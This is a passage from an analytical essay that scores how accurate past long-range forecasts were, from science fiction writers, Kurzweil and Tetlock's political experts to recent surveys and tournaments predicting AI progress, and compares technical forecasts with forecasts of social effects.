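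The percentages are less precise than they look. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assumed the author's average time horizon. Leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses also raises the percentages. If all of them counted as failures, Asimov would drop to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. Readers also disputed some of the individual scores. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than 50 years, and the first satellite went up eight years later. Arb scored his prediction as wrong because it took him to mean travel for ordinary people.

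Even the number of predictions in a text is a matter of judgement. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used AI models to find and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov, which Arb had already scored. One model found 6 predictions on some runs and 17 on others. In a typical run, Spicer's system found 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had found, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb.

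### Forecasts by specialists

In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each prediction on a five-point scale.

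The panel judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate, roughly the same share as for Asimov and Clarke. The best forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while Albright found that no other field did better than about 50%.

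Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than this record justified. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considered whether they meant something weaker, since some of the forecasts were so radical. But they gave odds as high as 83% to innovations on a separate list of 25 "less likely" ones, so they must have thought each of the 100 main forecasts was even more likely. About half as many came true as they expected.

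In a larger study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine factors and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts that used quantitative methods were more accurate than those that relied on judgement, and shorter-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 report on the same research, which Carie Mullins prepared for the US Defense Department. In that report, methods based on trends predicted the timing of new technology better than expert opinion did. The methods may not have caused the difference, because forecasters can only extend a trend where someone has kept records of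 it, and such questions may be easier to forecast.

The most favourable result comes from military technology. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, checked several authors' 1990s predictions for 2020 and called their accuracy "respectably high". Armed forces take decades to develop and buy equipment, so some of what they used in 2020 may already have been in planning in the 1990s. Karnofsky also mentions accuracy rates of 76% and 37% from two other papers, but says they are difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the predictions were.

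### Ray Kurzweil, from 7% to 86%

Kurzweil has made hundreds of dated predictions, most of them based on the idea that technological progress speeds itself up. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, has praised their "stunning" accuracy of 86%. That figure matches Kurzweil's own count, in which 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", or off by a year or two. Others have reached very different results:

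| Scorer | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions | 86% | 14% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% true or weakly true | 46% false or weakly false |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Dan Luu, a software engineer | 59 from a Wikipedia list, mostly about 2009 and 2019 | 7% | 93% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% true or weakly true | 67% false or weakly false |

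For *Assessing Kurzweil*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong divided Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into separate statements and organised the volunteers, who rated each statement from 1 (true) to 5 (false). The two groups' scores for the same statements differed by 12 percentage points, so different volunteers could easily have produced a score of 35% or 50%, though both groups' scores were far below 86%.

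How Armstrong divided the text also affected the result. Kurzweil had written that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong split this into two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore scored 50% on the sentence, even though its only bold claim was wrong.

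Luu scored the list that Diamandis had cited in support of the 86%, and read every prediction strictly. Kurzweil expected people in 2009 to use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Only the book-sized ones were in use, so Luu counted the whole prediction as wrong, though a more generous scorer might have called it partly true. He left out predictions he considered too vague or meaningless, including one that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations a second, which was technically true. Of the 59 predictions he scored, he counted 4 as correct. Including the most arguable cases would have made it 7 out of 62, or 11%.

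Many of the predictions on Luu's list concern 2019, and Armstrong's volunteers also rated Kurzweil's predictions for that year much less accurate than those for 2009. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they judged 12% of the 2019 predictions true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The volunteers agreed most about the failures in virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so realistic that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room.

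Luu objects that even the 12% is too high, because it comes from adding up every vote on every prediction. A prediction that half of the volunteers call true and half call false therefore adds many "true" votes to the total, even though the volunteers didn't agree that it came true. When Luu averaged the votes for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 counted as true. But an average gives a lot of weight to a few volunteers who misread a statement. A reader who reanalysed the ratings found that "true" was the most common answer for 14 predictions, or 13%, close to the 12% Luu rejected.

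All of these scores give little credit to predictions that came true a few years late. Speech recognition, live captions and live conversation translation became good enough for everyday use only around 2019 or later. In 2022, Luu marked as false the prediction that computers would be creating art and music in every field by 2019, but systems that could do so became common within a few years. Kurzweil's book might have helped someone choose a career in 1999, but anyone who invested money based on its dates would probably have lost it.

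Kurzweil's predictions about biology were even less accurate. In 2001, he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu points out that the actual annual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved his date for gains of more than a year annually to 2029.

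### "Fine" or poor?

Karnofsky and Luu draw opposite conclusions from records like these. Karnofsky calls the three writers' record "fine" and Kurzweil's between "mediocre" and "fine". The writers gave few reasons and no probabilities, yet they got about half of their technology predictions right over 30 years or more. He argues that current forecasts of advanced AI, which rest on surveys, long reports and explicit probabilities, should do at least as well. He thinks they are worth taking seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov's.

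Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Most had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Besides Kurzweil, he gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, based on about half of one book, and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. He then looked for methods that these futurists had in common:

- They applied one or two big ideas to every subject. Kaku thought technologies based on quantum effects would win, so he expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020.
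- They assumed that exponential growth would continue. Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock* in 1970, built his argument on several trends that were about to stop, including the growth in how fast people could travel.
- They knew too little about the subject to see what a trend would lead to. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to get cheaper, and concluded that homes would have a large number of them by 2005.
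- They did not study their own mistakes. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When this did not happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

Pessimists such as Ehrlich did no better than optimists. In Luu's view, people who understood a field in depth predicted it much better. He gives the programmer Steve Yegge a score of 50% for predictions about software over five to ten years, and considers Microsoft's internal memos from the 1990s about the internet remarkably accurate. But he admits that he chose these examples from memory because he already knew they had done well, so they are much weaker evidence than the failures. Expertise was not always enough. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft when the iPhone came out, had excellent information but said the phone had no chance of a significant market share.

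Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up in favour of his own conclusion. Arb gave full marks to some passages that Luu would not count as predictions, such as questions about how computers might affect sport. Luu also argues that putting probabilities on a forecast does not make it more accurate if the probabilities depend on a guess. His example is an Open Philanthropy model of when transformative AI would arrive. The model's results depended heavily on an estimate of how cheap computing would become.

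Readers made two good objections to Luu's method. He treated every answer below "true" as false, but a prediction for 2010 that comes true in 2011 is a much smaller mistake than one that never comes true. He also criticised futurists for being too certain after refusing to score statements that something "may" happen, which left out anyone who had expressed doubt in that way.

Luu and Karnofsky also both chose whom to study in ways that could affect their results. Futurists may become famous because their claims are exciting, which would make Luu's group unusually reckless. Science fiction writers whose ideas dated badly may have lost their readers, which would make Karnofsky's group unusually good at prediction.

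Much of the disagreement between Luu and Karnofsky is about how accurate predictions need to be. Luu asks whether someone who believed these futurists would have had an accurate picture of the world decades later, and they clearly would not have. Karnofsky asks whether long-range predictions are good enough to be worth preparing for. Even a 30% chance that a claim will come true can justify a lot of preparation if the claim is important enough, so most of Luu's criticism does not undermine Karnofsky's weaker conclusion. But Karnofsky cannot use a success rate of about half as the probability of any particular claim about AI, because success rates vary widely even between similar forecasters. Asimov and Heinlein were both thoughtful writers interested in science, and their success rates on surprising predictions were 48% and 6%.

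### Why it is hard to learn from these scores

In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for studies that could show how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded that he could learn little from them, for reasons that apply to nearly every score above.

Many forecasts are too vague to check. One forecast, made in 1964, was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Another was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. If this described the internet, the decade in which it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

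Precise forecasts can be hard to check too, because the necessary statistics may not exist. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. Researchers found two sources, but neither had a figure for that exact year. Even with good data, someone has to decide how much error to allow. Another 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, up from 4.1 billion in 1975. The actual figure was about 6.15 billion, so the predicted total was 3% too high, but the predicted increase was 10% too high.

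Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is an excellent result if they were 50% sure of each and a terrible one if they were 90% sure. Kahn and Wiener, unusually, revealed roughly how confident they were.

The results also usually lack a baseline for comparison. Anyone can get a perfect score by making only safe predictions, such as that the world's population will still exceed five billion in ten years. To judge whether 45% was good for Kahn and Wiener, a researcher would need to know what other informed people in 1967 thought of the same 100 innovations, and nobody asked them. Arb tried to address this with ratings of surprise, but the scorers already knew what had happened, which made it hard to judge how unlikely something like a smartphone seemed in 1964.

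Finally, most forecasters had little reason to be accurate. Muehlhauser found that even the best-known long-range studies had no apparent plan for checking the results. Futurists who earn their living from books and talks may do better by making as many predictions as possible. Luu calculates that someone who makes 500 predictions with 4% accuracy will have 20 successes to advertise.

To get better evidence, Muehlhauser commissioned a new study from Mullins. The study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year, which led to strange verdicts on other kinds of forecasts, and Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from it. Because of these problems, a success rate of 45% describes a particular list and a particular group of scorers, and is weak evidence about forecasts made by different people with different methods. The problems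 do not make the old predictions look better or worse than they were.

### Do predictions about social life do worse?

Comparisons within a single collection are more reliable, because the same people scored everything in the same way. In Arb's data, all three writers did better on what technology could do than on its effects on the economy or culture (51% to 35% overall). A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the predictions were independent, but many were related. Clarke made about 70% of the predictions, and those about society may have been bolder than those about technology.

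Muehlhauser had formed a similar impression from reading old predictions and histories of invention. In *Futurism's Track Record*, he wrote that futurists were fairly good at judging what would be technically possible, though often too optimistic about when it would arrive. But they were poor at predicting the social consequences, or which workable inventions people would want to buy.

Some failures on Albright's list fit this explanation. The United States had already tested nuclear explosives for moving earth when Kahn and Wiener wrote, so they were right that it could be done, but they were wrong to think that governments and the public would accept the cost and the fallout. Similarly, Clarke predicted in 1964 that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth, and that within about 50 years someone could do business from Bali as well as from London. The equipment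 was available by then, but most office workers kept commuting until they had to work from home during the pandemic in 2020.

Predictions about whole societies were often less accurate. Toffler expected companies and governments to replace their hierarchies with temporary teams between 1995 and 2020. The designer Jacque Fresco wrote in 1969 that within ten years Americans could probably receive $100,000 a year for life, tax-free, in return for working three hours a week for five years. He thought automation could produce enough wealth for this, but paid little attention to who would own that wealth or why they would share it.

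Whether advanced AI will arrive is a question about computing, the field Kahn and Wiener predicted most accurately. Past forecasters did worst on questions like how AI would change families, schools and working hours. Readers can therefore reasonably trust a forecast of the technology more than the same author's account of life with it.

### Keynes's 15-hour week

The best-known example of the difference is the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in 100 years. People would then need very little work to satisfy their basic needs, and he suggested three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week to share out the remaining work.

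Keynes's forecast has four years left to run, but the part about income has already come true. A rise of four to eight times in a century requires growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. American income per person, at its long-run trend of 2% a year, is now nearly seven times its 1930 level, and British income per person has risen more than fourfold. Keynes had assumed no major wars and no large increase in population. A world war began within ten years, and the world's population has quadrupled since 1930, so his income forecast proved more robust than he expected.

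Working hours are still far above Keynes's figure, with a full-time week in American manufacturing at about 40 hours. He was right that people would take some of their gains as free time, but they took much of that time as longer education and retirement instead of a shorter working week.

He could have made the same mistake with a more careful method. If American factory hours had kept falling after 1940 at the rate they had fallen since 1870, they would reach about 21 a week by 2030. Extending past trends predicted income well but not hours, and nothing in the figures for 1940 showed which trend was about to end.

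Keynes's predictions about income and working hours also conflicted. If Americans cut their working week from 40 hours to 15 and produced the same amount per hour, income per person would fall from nearly seven times its 1930 level to about two and a half times. His income prediction therefore came true partly because Americans kept working much longer hours than he predicted.

He had recognised one reason why it might fail. Besides needs that people can satisfy completely, such as hunger, he described a desire to be better off than others, which may have no limit. He thought the needs that can be satisfied mattered more. People have also found many new things to buy since 1930, from air travel to new medical treatments. Employers often pay more per hour for full-time work, and many people like their jobs.

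Working hours depend on more than technology. According to the OECD, German workers average about 1,340 hours a year, or 26 a week, while Americans average about 1,800, or 35 a week, even though both countries have much the same machines. Laws, unions, taxes and habits account for much of the difference, and a forecaster in 1930 would have had to predict all of them. But Keynes's error is only a partial guide to advanced AI. He expected people to choose shorter hours because they were rich, whereas AI could reduce working hours by leaving employers with no reason to hire people.

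### When forecasters expected too little

Collections of old predictions are good at revealing excessive optimism, because they include predictions that failed, such as flying cars and undersea cities. They omit changes that nobody predicted, and a futurist who failed to foresee antibiotics or the web does not get a lower score. The scores therefore measure how often predicted changes happened, but not how much unpredicted change occurred.

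In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gives his impression that educated opinion has almost always greatly underestimated what would become technically possible. Occasionally someone foresaw more, as Murray Leinster did in a 1946 short story describing homes with networked computers that could answer questions. But thousands of stories appeared in those years, and readers had no way of knowing which one to believe.

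Kurzweil was sometimes too cautious. In 1990, he predicted that a computer would beat the world's best chess player by 2000, and one did in 1997. AI's recent progress in mathematics also came sooner than most of the economists expected, meeting part of their rapid scenario four years early.

A cautious forecaster can build an excellent record and still miss the changes that matter most. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's critic in the previous section, had won all 23 of his settled public bets when Luu reviewed them. He usually waited for someone to make an extreme claim and bet against it. He bet, for example, that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and won by a month. Luu points out that this method can never predict a big change until it is already very likely. In January 2023, after ChatGPT had earned a D on one of his economics exams, Caplan bet that no AI would be able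 to get As on five out of six of his exams before 2029. About two months after the bet, a newer model got an A on the exam ChatGPT had taken.

Forecasters who correct for the last generation's mistakes can still be wrong. The physicist Gerard O'Neill studied earlier futurists more carefully than most of the people on Luu's list, and noticed that they had expected spaceflight to come later than it did. In 1981, he predicted many space colonies by about 2010.

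## How accurate are experts who put probabilities on the distant future?

Most of the futurists in the previous section gave no probabilities, so we can learn little from their records about whether they were overconfident. Forecasts with probabilities are easier to score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has collected such forecasts from political experts since the 1980s, and the last of his 25-year forecasts reached its end date in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Most forecasts about AI cover shorter periods, and many of them can now be checked too.

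### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, Tetlock's experts on nuclear weapons gave an average chance of 72% that North Korea would openly become a nuclear power within 25 years. Other forecasters gave 52%. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, so the experts' forecast scores (0.72 − 1)², or 0.08, and the other forecasters' scores 0.23. The experts gave Iran a 52% chance. Iran did not declare a bomb, so that forecast scores (0.52 − 0)², or 0.27.

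Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. The answer was "yes" for five of Tetlock's 42 questions about nuclear weapons over 25 years. Someone who answered 12% to all of them would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but would have rated Sweden as likely as Pakistan to build a bomb. They would have scored about 0.10, so a lower score requires some ability to tell the countries apart.

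### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock questioned 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both sets estimated how likely each of 21 countries or other groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also judged 40 possible border changes, such as the break-up of Sudan or a new border between Russia and Ukraine. Four forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as experts on the spread of nuclear weapons, and nine in 1997 counted as experts on borders. The rest were well-educated people who specialised in something else.

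Three countries on the lists became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change. The table gives average Brier scores. "Base rate" is the score for giving every question a probability equal to how often such events happened, a frequency nobody could have known in advance.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
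|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| All | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.07 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Nuclear experts' average error was about 40% lower than other forecasters'. Their alarms were also more reliable, since events they gave a chance above 50% failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. In forecasts about borders, experts did slightly worse than everyone else, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

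Accuracy also fell faster on borders than on nuclear weapons. The average Brier score, a measure of error, rose by about 0.005 for each extra year on borders and by about 0.002 on nuclear weapons. Error therefore grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders, though the true ratio could be between about 1.8 and 3.7 because both figures are rounded.

Poast suggests in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that building a nuclear bomb is so technical that well-informed outsiders miss important obstacles and overestimate how easily countries can do it. Border disputes require less technical knowledge, so experts have less of an advantage. Tetlock and colleagues add that borders change for many local reasons, while nuclear programmes need similar materials, skills and political decisions everywhere.

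### How much can 47 forecasters show?

Both the samples and the number of events were tiny. The experts' advantage in spotting new nuclear powers depends on three countries. The forecasters also had to hurry, spending about a minute on each country, which may have hidden some of their skill.

The scale was too coarse for rare events. Forecasters could choose only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, so someone who thought a country had a 3% chance of building a bomb had to answer zero. Of all answers, 65% were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier score, but it hides whether a forecaster thought an event was impossible or just very unlikely.

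Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance of success. Their results for nuclear weapons and borders are a poor guide to how well people can forecast a technology whose abilities can double in months. They present the results as evidence that some long-range forecasts can be accurate, and do not claim that most are.

A slightly different history might have changed the results. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if Iran had become a nuclear power after 2008, the experts' advantage grew a little. But the experts had given nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, compared with the others' 13%. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse on that question.

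Poast's more basic objection is that good theories of politics rarely give a plain yes or no. In 1990, the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to major war if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, so nobody can know whether he was right, and Poast is too generous in considering the forecast quite accurate. The conditional forecasts for 2050 described earlier have the same problem. If AI progress is slow, nobody will be able to score what economists expected under rapid progress.

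### What Tetlock's earlier work did and did not show

Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* found that experts predicted better than random guessing, though it is often cited as proof that they do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The experts struggled to beat educated people from other fields. They also had trouble beating simple extrapolation when they predicted changes of leader, changes of policy and economic statistics.

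The book's main results concerned forecasts of up to five years. Accuracy fell as the events got further away, at a rate that varied with the region, period and subject. Tetlock and colleagues now say that the book had no data on whether forecasting beyond five years was futile. People who cited it as proof that long-range forecasting was impossible were making a reasonable extrapolation from the decline in accuracy over shorter periods.

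In the newer study, accuracy depended heavily on the subject. Tetlock and colleagues measured how well forecasters ranked events that happened above those that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nuclear experts scored 0.98 on five-year forecasts and 0.97 on 25-year forecasts, while scores on borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The 25-year nuclear forecasts therefore separated events from non-events better than the five-year border forecasts did.

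### How small yearly risks add up

Long-range forecasts also require some arithmetic that people often get wrong. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T years is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war means a 63% risk of at least one war over a century. Adding the yearly risks would give 100%, which is too high because it counts centuries with several wars more than once. Someone who gives the same 1% for the whole century understates the risk by a factor of 63.

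Tetlock's forecasters followed the formula only roughly. When they gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years, their forecasts for 10 and 25 years were usually lower than the formula implied. Their forecasts of nuclear war show a similar pattern:

| Chance of nuclear war, forecast in 1997 | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
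| What 5% a decade implies | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| What 13% a decade implies | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The experts' average forecasts fit a constant risk very closely, while the others' long-range forecasts were much lower than a constant risk would imply given their own ten-year figure. Averaging could explain some of the gap, since the others disagreed widely about the risk. They may also have expected the risk to decline.

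Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the risk over a century. If someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the average is still 1%, but the chance over a century is 43% instead of 63%, because there is a 50% chance that the event can never happen.

The formula can help check forecasts about AI. In September, Christiano estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. A constant 4% a year would add up to only 11.5% over three years, so his estimates imply that the annual risk is rising. This fits his view that AI is improving quickly, but it also means that the formula is unsuitable for extending his one-year figure over 25 years.

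### AI forecasts, first too fast and then too slow

Early AI researchers expected human-level machines within a generation. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly 40. In 1965, Simon expected that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could. Two years later, Marvin Minsky expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

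Forecasts from 2016 were less biased. That year, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the results in 2023 and found that the researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late, an accuracy it called "mind-boggling". Levermore (2023) calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the forecasts, only slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. The two results are compatible because the researchers' dates were not too early or too late overall, but the researchers were not very good at predicting which milestones would come first. Levermore's method also rounded some forecasts down, which may have made the researchers look worse than they were.

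In the next survey, in 2022, researchers estimated that several milestones were about five years away, but ChatGPT reached them within months, according to a reader's comment on Levermore's post *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*.

Also in 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have come due. On four tests of AI, experts had given an average chance of 25% to the results that occurred, and superforecasters 10%. The superforecasters' worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, where they gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching the gold-medal standard as early as it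 did. That forecast scores 0.95, almost the worst possible.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has regularly surveyed AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others since 2025, has also underestimated AI in mathematics and programming. The experts' median forecast was a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 (AIgazine, *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*) and a 60% chance by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the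 next day.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, mostly made the opposite mistake. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The forecasters graded their own predictions, and they averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Weighting all 15 equally would have given 75%.

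In a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, 421 people predicted what would happen in 2025. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for 2025 with what happened.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion Tournament, 2022** | | |
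| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Reached in July 2025 |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | Experts 21.4%, superforecasters 9.3% | Happened |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Experts 25%, superforecasters 7.2% | Happened |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | Experts 43.5%, superforecasters 20.1% | Happened |
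| **Longitudinal Expert AI Panel** | | |
| AI helps solve a Millennium Prize problem | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Score on hard programming-contest problems in 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest software tasks AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| ***AI 2027*, April 2025** | | |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
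| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, at its rate in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| **AI Digest survey, for the end of 2025** | | |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |

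The programming-contest forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the task-length forecast comes from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AI reached over 90% of the experts' median end-of-year forecast for task length while the panel was still answering the question.

These results do not justify treating every AI forecast as too slow. The tournament's four misses all came from the same boom in language models, so they are much weaker evidence than four unrelated mistakes would be. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected rapid progress overestimated AI's ability to fix software and underestimated its ability to find security flaws. The tournament's participants were also far too optimistic about other technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32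 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but they removed only 0.01 million.

Forecasts can depend as much on a question's wording as on the event. In November 2025, 230 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize problem, in answer to isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires AI to work independently and a mathematics journal to publish the proof after peer review. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. If the journal was slow to publish, a forecaster who predicted a late date could be judged correct even though AI had solved the problem years earlier.

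Individual participants in the tournament also did no better than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow trends, which favoured these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

### Does accuracy about AI carry over to its social effects?

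Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted both what AI could do and how the world would respond, which allows a small comparison. Their forecasts of AI test scores were mostly close. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to earn a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

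They therefore underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error, but Epoch AI calculates that applying typical growth assumptions to the correct figure would still have given at most about $19 billion. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on these questions partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Two questions are too few to measure a general difference, and revenue and opinion polls are weak evidence of how people live.

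The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from 4.1%, according to AIgazine. The figure was 5.3% in August 2026, so it would have to grow by about a third every year to reach 18% in time. The panel may have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and overestimated how quickly offices would adopt it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one panel member compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because new abilities take time to get past local regulations.

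AI's success in mathematics could also mislead forecasters about what it will do in other fields. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, from Understanding AI, raises the possibility that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding.

Forecasters' past accuracy does not yet show whom to believe about more distant dates such as 2050. In the Persuasion Tournament, people who did well on the questions resolved so far held much the same range of views about catastrophes by 2100 as those who did badly. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass all workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

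In Tetlock's results, expertise helped with predictions about nuclear weapons, where technical obstacles matter, but not with predictions about borders, which depend more on local politics. Building AI seems more like the nuclear case, and how schools, employers and families use it seems more like the border case. Knowledge of AI might therefore be less useful for predicting its effects than for predicting its development. This is only an analogy, since Tetlock did not ask about technology.

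### A tournament that runs to 2122

Metaculus has also run a tournament on 30 statistics published by Our World in Data, a website on global trends. In 2022 and early 2023, members of the public and a smaller group of Metaculus's most accurate forecasters predicted each figure for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. The first two dates have passed, but some official statistics for 2025 are not yet available.

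| Median forecast for 2025 | Top forecasters | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 8.18 billion | 8.21 billion | About 8.2 billion |
| Objects launched into space | 4,300 | 4,000 | 4,510 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions, in billion tonnes | 38.1 | 36.2 | About 38.1 |
| Nuclear warheads in military stockpiles | 9,520 | 9,380 | About 9,610 |
| People living in liberal democracies | 1.0 billion | 1.1 billion | About 0.6 billion |
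| Speed of the fastest supercomputer, in billion billion calculations a second | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Calculations used to train the largest AI system | 2.9 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 | About 5 × 10^26 |

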